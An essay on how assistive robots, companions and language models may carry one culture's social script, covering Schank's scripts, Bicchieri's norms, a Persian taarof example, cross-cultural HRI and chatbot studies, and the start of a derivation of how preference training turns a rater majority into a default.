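# Cultural pluralism and the risk that assistive AI imposes one social script on users

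## What is a social script, and how does a machine come to have one?

Assistive systems are robots and programs that help people with daily life, care or communication, such as a robot that leads exercises in a nursing home or a program that drafts a person's messages. How a system behaves towards users depends on assumptions about how to greet, refuse, advise, comfort and show respect. These manners differ between societies and within them. Cultural pluralism, the presence of several sets of manners side by side, makes this a practical problem because people with different manners often get the same product. If its assumptions come from one culture, the system may misread users from another, help them less well, or slowly change how they behave.

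Most of the research concerns care robots, companions and language-model assistants. The care robots are mainly socially assistive robots, which help more through conversation and social behaviour than through physical work. Companions are robots or chatbots that mainly provide company or emotional support. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The categories overlap because language models are now the core of most assistants and many social robots.

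### Scripts

The term "script" comes from artificial-intelligence research in the 1970s, when Roger Schank and Robert Abelson were trying to get programs to understand stories. *Using Knowledge to Understand* (Schank, 1975) describes a script as a causal chain that gives the normal course of a familiar situation. Furcy (1999) summarises the definition in Schank and Abelson's 1977 book as "a stereotyped sequence of actions that defines a well-known situation".

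Schank's standard example is the restaurant. The script has four roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes (entering, ordering, eating, leaving), and each action makes the next one possible. Eating and paying are fixed, but the rest can vary, since in a cafeteria the customer picks up the food instead of ordering it. Certain words and circumstances, which Schank calls headers, activate the script. Examples are "diner", "out to eat", or simply hunger. A reader can then fill in what a story leaves out. If John went into a restaurant and found his hamburger tasteless, he presumably sat down first. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) reported a program called SAM that used scripts in this way, so machines have had social scripts for about half a century.

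Schank wrote his restaurant script from the customer's point of view, and the waitress would need a different one. He also held that people have no script for situations they don't know. Bower and colleagues (1979) called scripts cultural stereotypes, and said that each person learns hundreds of them, from experience or from other people, along with some personal variations. In the restaurant script the customer leaves a tip, which is not customary in Japan. A program that applied the script to a story set in Tokyo would infer a tip, and its output would not mark the inference as a guess.

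A social script, then, is the sequence of actions people expect in a familiar situation such as a greeting, a visit or a refusal.

### Norms

A script gives the order of events but doesn't explain why leaving out a step can hurt someone. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), supplies that part. In its opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, she takes a rule of behaviour R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets these conditions:

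1. They know that R exists and that it applies in S.
2. They prefer to follow R in S, provided that
   - (a) they believe enough of P follows it (empirical expectations), and
   - (b) they believe enough of P expects them to follow it (normative expectations).

For some people, (b) is not enough. They also have to believe that the others want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

The preference in condition 2 is conditional, which distinguishes a norm from a habit. People brush their teeth whatever the neighbours do, but they follow a norm because of what they believe about others, and if those beliefs change, so does their behaviour. Under this definition, a norm can also exist without being followed. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, who mended their roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt. The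 norm of returning favours was still in force, and people arranged their lives to avoid the situations in which it applied.

### An invitation, answered twice

An invented case shows how scripts and norms interact in a machine. Navid, who lives in Toronto, has a great-aunt who grew up in Shiraz. She writes to invite him to dinner on Friday, and he wants to go. He tells his AI assistant, in English, to answer her and say she mustn't go to any trouble for him.

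One assistant drafts a direct refusal that thanks the great-aunt for the kind thought, asks her not to cook, and says Navid will eat at home and see her another time. Another assistant drafts a ritual refusal, saying Navid couldn't possibly put her to such trouble. She insists, as she and Navid both knew she would, and the assistant's next draft accepts with thanks and offers to bring fruit. Both assistants write politely, but Navid gets to dinner only with the second assistant's drafts.

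The great-aunt's script is called taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) describes its repeated offers, refusals and insistence, and presents a test of 450 role-play scenes based on it. Under taarof, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline before accepting. There are exceptions. When an employee brings a traditional tea from home for everyone at a meeting, a refusal from the chief executive could look disrespectful.

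Bicchieri's conditions fit Navid fairly well. He knows the rule (decline first, accept when the host insists) and that it covers invitations from older relatives. He has watched his cousins follow it, and he believes his great-aunt expects him to follow it too. Neither expectation holds with his Canadian friends, so he just says yes. The fit is imperfect because Bicchieri counts rules of etiquette as conventions, where people mostly want to do what others do, and reserves "social norm" for cases where following the rule can go against a person's interests. Ritual refusal is a borderline case, since a guest who wants to say yes has to say no and trust the host to insist, and the family may well gossip about a guest who doesn't refuse first.

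### Why a system needs both kinds of expectation

A system's social-expectation model is the part that predicts which behaviour people will find appropriate. Engineers can write it by hand, or a program can learn it from data. Bicchieri's analysis gives reasons to doubt any such model that covers only one kind of expectation.

Suppose a model represented only what people usually do. Bicchieri describes a society where bribery is widespread and tolerated although many people condemn it. The model would predict the bribery but contain no information about the disapproval. It would also have trouble with prohibitions. Where people obey a rule against staring at strangers, nobody stares, and the model can't distinguish a forbidden act from one that nobody happens to want to do.

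A model that instead knows only what people say one ought to do will recommend manners that people praise but don't practise. If Navid's family had dropped the ritual years ago while still speaking fondly of it, the second draft would sound stiff or sarcastic. If the family still performed the ritual but nobody minded a plain yes, he could safely skip it. To tell these situations apart, the model needs to know both what people do and what they say one ought to do. It needs this information about the right population, which here is one family rather than "Iranians" or "Torontonians".

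Even a model that gets both right predicts only what others will accept. Bicchieri gives the example of a community where most women dislike wearing a veil but each believes the others think she should. They all wear it, and each takes the others' compliance as a sign that they believe in it. An accurate model of social expectations would rate the veil as appropriate there but would not show whether anyone wants to wear it.

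### Rules, roles and bodies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* article compares norms to a grammar, which nobody designed. A machine's script is easier to trace, because at several points somebody chose a rule, a shape, a test group or a data set.

Hand-written rules are the most visible source of a machine's social script. Schank's restaurant script was written this way, as was the life story that the Roboceptionist, a robot receptionist at Carnegie Mellon University, told visitors in instalments. Rules can also be based on a psychological theory, which is less obvious. Many robot designers build in a "theory of mind", a model for inferring what a person believes and wants. Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, argue that the underlying psychology took non-autistic sociability as its standard and defined autistic children by what they supposedly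 lacked. They argue that a robot with such a model has that standard built in too.

Designers also choose what a robot is for. *Unsocial Robots* argues that a Western picture of the person as a separate individual has led to many one-to-one assistants, companions and carers, when robots that mediate within groups would be more useful. In her book on Japanese robots, which The Japan Society reviewed, Jennifer Robertson examines a government plan for care and companion robots to solve the problems of ageing and labour shortage. She concludes that advanced technology serves as cover for traditional, patriarchal values in the plan.

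Selma Šabanović's *Emotion in robot cultures* (2010) gives the fullest account of designers' assumptions. It compares American and Japanese social robots using two models of the self from cultural psychology. The independent self, which psychologists associate with the US, consists of a person's own thoughts and feelings, and others rely on the person to state them. The interdependent self, associated with Japan, takes shape in relationships, and listeners infer more of a person's feelings from the situation.

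Kismet, an infant-like robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, follows the first model. An internal "emotion system" makes its face show anger, happiness, surprise, sadness, disgust, interest and calm. When someone shakes a toy too fast in front of it, it shows distress and pulls away, which signals the person to stop. The Japanese robot Muu has one large eye, a soft round body and ambiguous sounds. Its designers deliberately left it incomplete so that people would supply the meaning. They were thinking of Noh masks, whose neutral faces seem to change expression with the tilt of the head and the events on stage. The designer of Paro, a robot seal, similarly reasoned that it needed few functions because people would bring their memories to it. One woman in a nursing home wept because Paro reminded her of her late husband.

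Each design requires something different from its user. Kismet depends on people showing what they feel. A care robot designed this way would do little for an older person who expects a good carer to notice unspoken discomfort, while someone used to plain statements might find Muu blank. When Muu came to Eindhoven University of Technology, Christoph Bartneck gave it an eyebrow and a mouth. Šabanović asks whether Western users need such explicit signals or whether designers only assume they do, but her study includes no user tests that could answer this.

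Šabanović's account interprets selected robots, and it is hard to refute because it can accommodate very different designs. Japan is also famous for realistic androids, which look like the opposite of Muu, but Šabanović fits them in by pointing out that their makers, too, talk about the effect on people. She does warn that cultural models mix and change, and that robots from one region needn't share a logic. The meaning of "culture" here is also disputed. Her later paper, *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (Šabanović, 2014), shows that Japanese roboticists invoke culture to ground their research and help it win acceptance, so some of what designers say about tradition may be advocacy. It is safer to conclude only that the robots differ in what they require of people, whatever the reason.

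Designers may not notice that they are making such choices. Cheon and Su, in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots*, analysed interviews with 27 pioneers of humanoid robotics, who said very little about values beyond engineering ones such as physical safety. Seventeen had entered the field by chance or drifted into it. But the interviews were life histories recorded for another project, so the pioneers' silence about other values is weak evidence that they had none.

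### Test groups, text and ratings

A system can also pick up a script from the people developers test it on. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) built a reply assistant that labels each relevant fact about a situation as observed, inferred or unknown, and asks the user at most one question before it drafts. Nine native Chinese speakers ranked its replies clearly ahead of those from two simpler versions, with a mean rank of 1.61 (1 is best, 3 worst) against 2.08 and 2.31. Three native Japanese speakers judged matched Japanese replies, and there the plainest version had the best mean rank, 1.87 against PragAlign's 1.97, with no significant difference overall. Three people are too few to establish what Japanese speakers prefer, but a team that had tested only in Chinese would have had good statistical grounds for calling its assistant better without qualification. Sometimes developers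 barely consider future users. *Staging the Robot*, an ethnography of robotics labs in Japan and the UK in 2022 and 2023, reports that the official enthusiasm for care robots often overlooks the perspectives of their intended users.

Language models get much of their social script from their training text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that systems trained mostly on English tend towards the directness of English-speaking countries. Gohari Sadr and colleagues' results are consistent with that. The five models they tested, all from 2024 and now well behind the best, gave the expected response in 34 to 42% of scenes that called for taarof and in 76 to 93% of scenes that called for directness. Native Persian speakers scored 82% on the taarof scenes. But every model's score rose when the same scenes were given in Persian, and DeepSeek V3 went from 37% to 69%. The training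 text had therefore evidently contained much of the taarof script. In Schank's terms, an English prompt was a poor header for that script, even when it named Iran as the setting.

After the text come the ratings. Developers collect judgements of which answers are better, from people or from other models, and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. This step can move a model a long way. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on appropriate and inappropriate answers to taarof scenes. With a training set of only 532 items, its score on new scenes that called for taarof rose from 37% to 79%, close to native speakers. It improved slightly on the direct scenes as well, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. (GPT-4 did the grading, against expectations that native speakers had reviewed.)

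The raters' standard therefore matters a great deal. A general-purpose politeness classifier passed 84% of the untrained model's answers, but only 42% met Persian expectations. Raters who judged politeness in that general sense would have accepted the direct refusal to Navid's great-aunt, and training on their ratings would have reinforced it. Combining the ratings of people who disagree also raises an arithmetic problem.

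### Defaults

A default is what a system does when it knows nothing particular about the user. Bicchieri also applies the word to people, counting norms among the "default rules" that memory supplies when a situation looks familiar. A machine's default combines all the earlier choices and the settings the product ships with.

An assistant's social script can vary in ways that users have no reason to suspect. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models draft emails to a supervisor and scored the drafts for "high-context" style, meaning indirect wording, apologies and softened requests. All three models produced much more of it from Japanese prompts than from English ones, and GPT-5.5 produced the least in both languages. Navid typed his instruction in English because he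 lives in Toronto, so an assistant can infer something about him from the language but nothing about what his great-aunt expects. A system like PragAlign could mark her expectations as unknown and ask him about them.

### Three harms and the evidence for each

The direct refusal could harm Navid in different ways, and a study that detects one of them may miss the others.

The system may misread him, taking "no trouble" to mean "no". To show that this happens, researchers need to ask users what they meant and compare error rates between groups. They also need a human baseline, since even native speakers departed from the expected answer in 18% of the taarof scenes. Gohari Sadr and colleagues have that baseline, but their models played assigned roles (an employee, a student, a parent) in invented scenes and never had to interpret a real user's wishes. So the models' low scores suggest that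 misreading is likely but don't measure how often it happens.

The system may also serve Navid worse without misunderstanding anything. He might get the right message only after three rewrites that a user with other manners would not have needed. Satisfaction scores can't establish this, because people differ in how they use rating scales and in what they expect. The right measure is how much the system helps each group, compared with people who do the same task unaided. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote with or without AI suggestions. The Americans gained more productivity, and the Indians needed more effort to get similar benefits. The Indians' writing also moved towards American patterns.

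That movement points to the last harm, a change in the user's own conduct over time. It is the most serious of the three and the hardest to show. Sakai and colleagues come closest to showing it. They asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to a supervisor, each in their own language. Participants wrote the first unaided and the other two with an AI draft available, one direct and one high-context. The direct draft shifted Japanese writers' style by 3.70 markers per 100 words, while the high-context draft shifted it by 0.23. The pattern reversed for Americans, who shifted by 4.90 with the high-context draft and 0.53 with the direct one, so the pressure does not run only from West to East.

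Part of this pattern follows almost automatically from how much of the draft people kept. On average, between 87 and 95% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft, so most emails ended up close to it, and a draft far from a writer's habits was bound to move the score further. The researchers had also chosen the drafts for maximum contrast, and they excluded people who didn't call up both drafts, which removed 36% of the Americans. The experiment shows that people send messages in a style that isn't theirs when a machine offers one. Whether they write differently afterwards is unknown, because the unaided email always came first. Testing this would require another unaided email at the end and one some months later, along with a comparison group, since manners also change without AI.

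It would need to follow the recipients too. If Navid and his cousins send direct answers for a few years, their great-aunt will stop expecting the ritual, and they will stop expecting it of each other. Under Bicchieri's definition, the conditions for following the norm are then no longer met, even for relatives who liked it. Sakai and colleagues suggest that AI-drafted email could change recipients' expectations in this way, but their experiment measured only the senders.

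## Do people in different cultures want different behaviour from robots and companions?

The blunt refusal could hurt Navid's great-aunt because it reached her as a message from Navid. People may apply different standards to a machine that speaks for itself. Someone who would resent a curt nurse might not mind a curt robot, or might even prefer one. If so, a system with a single social script would do less harm than the taarof example suggests. Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) have been testing this for about two decades. More recently, others have asked chatbot users similar questions.

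Comparing average scores between countries doesn't get far. If Chinese participants rate a robot lower than Americans do, they may dislike its manner, dislike robots in general, or simply use rating scales differently. The better experiments therefore give both groups two versions of the robot and look at a difference of differences. For a robot that gives advice either as a hint or plainly, it is

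D = (C_hint − C_plain) − (A_hint − A_plain)

where C and A are the average responses of the Chinese and the American participants. Anything that moves both of a group's averages by the same amount, such as a habit of marking low, cancels out. If D is close to zero, the robot's manner matters about equally to both groups, whatever they think of robots. If it is clearly different from zero, a manner that works for one group works less well for the other.

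### Hints and plain advice

Rau, Li and Li (2009) ran an early experiment on this with a Lego robot and 16 German and 16 Chinese participants. The robot made recommendations either by telling the listener what to choose or by only hinting at it. According to *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020), a review of 50 studies, the Chinese participants preferred hints more strongly than the Germans did and accepted hinted recommendations more often. They also rated the robot as more likeable, trustworthy and credible.

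Sixteen people per group is very few. If the groups really differed by half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium-sized effect, a comparison of this size would detect the difference only a little more than one time in four. Studies this small also tend to exaggerate the differences they do find, because only a large difference can reach statistical significance.

The follow-up, *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010), therefore counts for more. It compared 80 Chinese and 80 American two-person teams and recorded how far people changed their decisions after hearing a robot's advice, which is better evidence than a rating. Relative to plain advice, hints changed the Chinese participants' decisions more than the Americans', so D was positive. The Chinese participants also had a more negative attitude to robots and relied less on the advice.

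That distrust may not have much to do with robots. In another experiment in the review, Evers and colleagues had 67 Americans and 68 Chinese consider a robot assistant and a human one. The Americans said they would trust and comply with both assistants more than the Chinese participants did. The Chinese participants became more comfortable with either assistant when the scenario placed it in their own group. Whether a robot belongs to their group may matter as much to them as how it phrases things.

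Wang and colleagues found that people followed a robot's advice more when its manner was familiar, and they conclude that robots should suit their users' culture. The finding is also a cause for concern, because the effect does not depend on the advice being good. A company could use a familiar manner to sell things as easily as a care home could use it to get people to drink enough water.

*Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues, 2015) examined what makes a robot persuasive in English and in Arabic. The study tested 48 Americans and 48 Lebanese with Lego robots that differed in how much they knew and how skilfully they spoke. The Lebanese were more likely than the Americans to follow the skilful speakers and less likely to follow a robot that knew a lot but spoke plainly. The Americans rated the robots as more credible and sociable overall,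 but a designer who looked only at those ratings would have missed the difference in which robots each group followed.

Salem and colleagues studied how a robot should admit that it doesn't know something. Their robot, a mannequin with a monitor in place of a head, either said so directly or apologised first. The 48 native Arabic speakers preferred the apology. They rated the apologetic robot as warmer and closer than the 44 native English speakers did, and accepted it as one of their own group. Both groups took part in Qatar, so a robot that chose its manners by country would have treated them alike. Lim and colleagues add that politeness seemed to make people's recall less accurate. This would matter for a robot that reminds people about medicines, because users might remember its instructions less accurately when it speaks the way they prefer.

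Sanoubari and Young, in *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, later showed Indian and American online workers a short video of three humanoid robots talking to each other in a style that kept or broke cultural norms. They then asked how appropriate the robots would be for a range of tasks. For the care of older adults, they found an association between participants' culture and the style they preferred. This result is weak because it concerns one task out of several and the participants were judging care for somebody else.

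### Distance, greetings and faces

Cultures also differ in how close people want to be. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* (2018) reports an online simulation in which 774 people in the US and India steered a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels that lets someone far away move about and talk. The two groups kept different distances from the people in the scene, consistent with earlier research on how far apart people stand in person. In this study, the users followed their own social scripts. If the maker adds automatic steering, the maker's idea of a proper distance replaces the operator's, and the person being approached may mistake it for the operator's own manners.

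Joosse and colleagues asked people to judge where a robot should stand when it joins a group. The Chinese participants preferred it closer than the Americans and Argentinians did, but only 29 of the 181 participants were Chinese.

It is hard to separate manners from language in greetings. Trovato and colleagues had robots greet about 60 people in Egypt and Japan, in either Arabic or Japanese. Both groups preferred the robot that spoke their language and felt some discomfort with the other. The robots' gestures changed along with their language, so the discomfort may have come from the unfamiliar gestures or from not understanding the language.

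Studies of robots' facial expressions have produced conflicting results. In another study by Trovato and colleagues, with 101 participants, Westerners were the best at reading a robot's expressions when these used Western facial features, and Asians when they used Asian ones. The Egyptian participants resembled the Asian ones, and both groups liked the robot's added symbols from Japanese comics. This suggests that robots need faces adapted to the local culture. *The effects of culture and context on perceptions of robotic facial expressions*, by Bennett and Šabanović, found much less difference between cultures in two experiments with 93 people. East Asian and Western participants recognised the robot's emotions about equally often, except for fear. Westerners were better at judging from the mouth alone, but East Asians did not have the advantage with the eyes and brows that earlier theories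 had predicted.

Bennett and Šabanović also varied the context in which people saw the face, and found that context could override the cultural differences, especially for fear. They suggest that with the right context, a robot might not need a face designed for each culture. For example, a robot that looks alarmed while pointing at a wet floor is easy to understand anywhere. However, a sample of 93 people is too small to rule out modest differences, and people can recognise an expression without welcoming it. A user might correctly read a robot's face as apologetic but still think the situation called for a spoken apology.

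### The robot-loving Japanese

Lim and colleagues find little support for the belief that Japanese people are unusually fond of robots, which is the starting point for many of these studies. When Bartneck and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven national groups, the Americans had the most positive attitudes towards robots. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, were more positive than non-owners, whatever their nationality. Destephe and colleagues showed French and Japanese participants a walking robot, and the French felt warmer towards it. How long participants had previously been exposed to robots accounted for the difference.

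So experience with robots can matter more than nationality, and it changes much faster. An attitude survey from 2007 describes people who had had little contact with robots.

Attitudes to robots are also a poor guide to whether people will use them. Conti and colleagues compared 37 British and 37 Italian psychology students who had met the small humanoid robot Nao. The British students trusted such robots more than the Italians did but were less willing to use them in their future work. Most of this research contrasts East with West, which would give no reason to expect a difference between two European countries.

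People who use a care robot may value different things about it depending on their culture. Shibata and colleagues collected evaluations of Paro, the robot seal, from 1,854 people in seven countries. Western and Eastern participants both liked Paro, but for partly different reasons. Western participants valued the comfort it gave and its likeness to a real animal, while Eastern participants valued the good impression it made and the way it encouraged them to keep interacting.

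### How much the robot experiments can support

Lim and colleagues criticise the studies they reviewed for low statistical power and for methods so varied that the results are hard to generalise. Their table of studies supports these criticisms. Of the 24 studies they class as experiments, half had fewer than 90 participants across all cultures combined. Eresha and colleagues compared 12 Germans with 12 Arabic participants to study how far a robot should stand from a person. One brain-activity study compared a single Japanese person with a single Chinese person. About half of the 50 studies included a Japanese sample, while whole regions hardly appear. Two of the 50 seem to report on the same sample.

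The participants also differ from the people care robots are for. In the experiments by Rau and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Evers and colleagues, their average age was in the early to mid-twenties. The CARESSES trial is an exception, as it tested a culturally adaptive robot with older people. Nearly all the studies sort people by country, which is a crude measure of culture. Most record a single short meeting, so they can't show whether people would feel differently about a robot's manner after a month.

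The robots in the older experiments are also outdated. A Lego robot with a handful of prepared lines spoke in one manner at a time, chosen by the experimenter. A robot with a current language model can hint, detect that the hint has failed, and then speak plainly. We can't infer from the experiments of 2009 and 2010 how users would respond to that. Sanoubari and Young studied hints and plain speech again with participants from other countries, but they used a video and different measures, so their study isn't a replication.

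The finding about hints has the best support. It appeared in two experiments, and the larger one measured decisions and tested whether the robot's manner affected the groups differently. The findings on distance also fit what researchers know about people. The other findings show that a robot's manners can matter to users, but they are too limited for a designer to use in choosing which manners suit which users.

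### What people say they want from AI

Companion systems raise the question of how close a relationship with a machine should be, as well as how the machine should phrase things. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) start from the independent and interdependent models of the self, which Šabanović used to interpret robots. They expect people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings to want control over AI, and people who see themselves as part of their surroundings to be more willing to connect with AI and let it influence them.

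In a pilot study, participants chose among seven pictures of a person and an environment, in which the sizes of the arrows showed which influenced the other. Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to favour an environment that influences the person. The main survey had 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one imaginary future AI and then described the ideal version. The percentages below are calculated from the averages that Ge and colleagues report for choices between two options.

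| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance of control over AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| Want AI to set the terms of interaction | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These differences are large, and a general tendency to give high or low ratings can't explain them, because the Chinese participants gave the lowest ratings for control and the highest for connection. They still wanted control, with an average rating well above the middle of the scale. Culture explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings for control, compared with 17% for connection. The African American results show that comparing countries can miss differences within a country. On most of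 these questions, African American participants' answers fell between those of the other two groups, although they share a country with one of them.

The survey has its own problems. The Chinese participants were younger, better off and more often male than the Americans. The differences in their answers held after statistical controls for these factors, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the groups could also differ in ways that weren't measured. About a third of the Chinese respondents failed the attention checks, compared with 11 to 15% of the Americans. Participants said how much connection they wanted with imaginary AI systems, but none of the six was a companion. One checked an assembly line, and the others managed homes, well-being, teamwork, education and wildlife conservation.

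Folk, Wu and Heine (2025) asked directly about chatbot companions. According to PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*, East Asians were more open to them, and familiarity with such chatbots didn't fully explain the difference. A stronger tendency to see technology as human-like partly explained it. But the participants, like those of Ge and colleagues, were responding to hypothetical situations.

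Social media posts about real products support the same conclusion. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* compares about one million discussions from the US and China. Chinese users tended to treat conversational agents as a source of pleasure, and saw those with a voice or a body as warmer and more competent. Americans saw the agents more as tools and had mixed feelings about them. In both countries people felt better about agents that seemed warm, so the populations may differ more in where they expect warmth than in whether they like it. People who post about chatbots are also a self-selected group, and each platform has its own norms for how people post.

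### Ten countries and a real chatbot

The East-West pattern is much less clear when people talk to an actual system. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) report two experiments in which a total of 3,500 people chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, a 2024 language model now well behind the best. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to it for about four minutes, mostly about everyday things such as food, then rated how human-like it seemed.

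People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found the chatbot more human-like (3.98 out of 5 on average) than people in the US, Germany, Japan and South Korea (3.29). The Japanese and South Korean results seem to conflict with the explanation that East Asians welcome chatbots because they more readily see technology as human. The studies can both be right, since Folk, Wu and Heine compared other groups and asked about imagined chatbots. Still, they support opposite predictions about how a Korean user would react.

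The other experiment changed the chatbot itself. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made four versions by separately varying human-like presentation (a human name, emoji, informal language and uneven reply times) and sociability (warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style). In the US, Germany, Brazil, Egypt, India and Japan, 400 people per country each used one version. The researchers measured trust partly with a game in which participants decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot.

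Across all six countries together, the most human-like version got longer conversations than the least human-like one, but no more points. The result on trust is fairly firm because statistical tests ruled out all but small effects. However, it covers only small talk, and people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a debt may respond differently.

The results differed by country. Brazilians engaged more with the more human-like versions, reported more trust in them and were more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust, less of a sense of friendship and less willingness to use the chatbot again, but only with the version that had the human-like presentation without the sociability. One interpretation from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues is that people used to human-like machines notice when the human touches are inauthentic.

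The abstract presents these effects as clearly dependent on culture, which is a stronger claim than the data support. Each version had only about 100 users per country. There are 108 estimates, from three comparisons with the plainest version on six outcomes in six countries. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look significant even if the design had no effect anywhere. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country results exploratory and warn against firm conclusions about particular countries. Their pooled results are much more reliable, and are evidence against any simple rule that a human-like manner increases trust.

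Older adults in Singapore also distinguished good company from human likeness. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that a university team had 140 people aged 60 to 89 talk to Ami Chat, a voice chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman who spoke in short, colloquial phrases. Participants were more inclined to use it if they found it authentic and the conversation reciprocal, but less inclined if they found it more human-like.

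At least these participants were the people such companions are meant for. But everyone met the same local character, so the study can't show that a Singaporean persona works better than another. The link between human likeness and reluctance also doesn't show that one caused the other. Someone who already disliked the idea of an artificial friend might have been more struck by how human it seemed.

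### A doll in the role of grandchild

Hyodol, a South Korean companion doll, is built around one culture's family roles. It has pigtails and a gingham dress and plays a grandchild. According to Geo News' *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026), an AFP report, the manufacturer says about 14,500 are in use, some in nursing homes and others with people who live alone and received them from local authorities. The doll reminds users about meals and medicines, sings, and tells them it loves them. It can converse through ChatGPT, but it also has hand-written scripts based on interviews conducted by the company's head, Kim Ji-hee.

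One of the first scripts was a greeting for a user who comes home: "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." The doll then asks to come along next time. It also asks users to pat its head, hold its hand and share snacks that it cannot eat. Kim made the doll dependent on purpose. She says many older Koreans have worked hard all their lives to provide for their families and feel a deep emptiness when nobody needs them any more.

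In Schank's terms, this is a script with fixed roles, in which the user is a grandmother who looks after the doll, and the doll waits for her. This reverses the usual picture of a care robot as a machine that helps a person. Ge and colleagues' survey suggests that people elsewhere might respond differently to such a design, since only 17% of European Americans wanted an AI that needs care from people. ElliQ, sold in the US for similar purposes, looks like a lamp.

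Kim's interviews explain why she chose the grandchild role, but they didn't compare it with any other, so they don't show that older Koreans want an artificial grandchild. Even a script that fits the local culture well can be wrong for an individual user. A woman who never had children might find the greeting painful, as might one whose grandchildren don't visit, and someone who has spent decades looking after others might be glad to stop.

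The doll clearly suits some users. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and lives alone, told AFP that it makes her laugh and never hurts her, and that she prefers its company to that of people.

### Is the one-to-one companion itself Western?

The studies so far concern the manners a companion should have. *Unsocial Robots* questions the one-to-one companion itself, which it traces to a Western picture of the person, and prefers robots that mediate within groups. It argues that a robot that chats with a single user simulates social life without adding to it, and ends up obstructing contact between people. On this view, the robot becomes a flatterer or a pretend friend, with little use in the long run. Translating its greetings or giving it a local face would not change this basic design.

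The argument has some appeal in care homes. If a robot that gets four residents to play cards together breaks down, they still have one another, which they would not if it had played with each of them separately. But the argument does not easily explain why one-to-one companions also come from East Asia. Paro is Japanese, and Hyodol comes from South Korea, which cultural psychologists would call interdependent. About 42% of South Korean households consist of one person, so living alone may explain the demand for such companions better than a philosophy of the self does.

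Defenders of the argument could reply that Hyodol supports it, since its makers had to give it a family role before it made sense to its users. It also keeps some connection to other people by passing some recordings about sleep, mood, meals and pain to welfare workers, with users' consent. But if a family role is enough to make a private companion suit an interdependent culture, the one-to-one form was not the obstacle.

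The preference for groups has hardly been tested properly. Fraune and colleagues compared 120 Americans and 141 Japanese and found that both liked meeting several robots better than meeting one, especially the Japanese. But this doesn't test the argument, which is about the number of people rather than robots. To test it, researchers would have to give comparable people in several countries either a private companion or a robot that brings them together with others, then count how often they see other people some months later. Bang already had little contact with her daughter, and AFP's interview can't show whether the doll now keeps her from other company or fills hours she would have spent alone.

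## Do language models favour one culture's social norms?

Kim Ji-hee wrote the Hyodol doll's greeting and can change it if users dislike it. ChatGPT generates the doll's free conversation, which has no comparable author, so researchers have to test the model to find out whose norms it follows.

Such a model can fail a user in three ways. It may lack information about the norm, it may explain the norm correctly when asked but leave it out of replies when nobody mentions it, or it may apply the norm to someone who doesn't want to follow it. An assistant with no information about taarof would send Navid's great-aunt a direct refusal, and so would one that could explain taarof on request but didn't use it. An assistant that used taarof for every Iranian family would write stiff, ritual messages for a cousin who gave up the custom years ago. More training data would help only with the first problem.

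### How a 70% majority becomes a default

Suppose developers show raters two replies to the great-aunt's invitation. Reply A is a plain yes and reply B is a ritual refusal. The developers pool all the ratings and find that 70% of raters prefer A.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out a common way to train on such ratings, in two steps. Developers first build a reward model, a program that gives each reply a number r, which is higher for replies that raters prefer. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two numbers:

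P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A − r_B) / (1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

For this chance to be 70%, the gap must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

The developers then train the language model to produce replies with a high reward, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is τ × KL. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and τ is a weight that the developers choose. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a reply is proportional to

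original probability × e^(r/τ)

With only two possible replies, this gives

odds of A against B = original odds × (0.7/0.3)^(1/τ)

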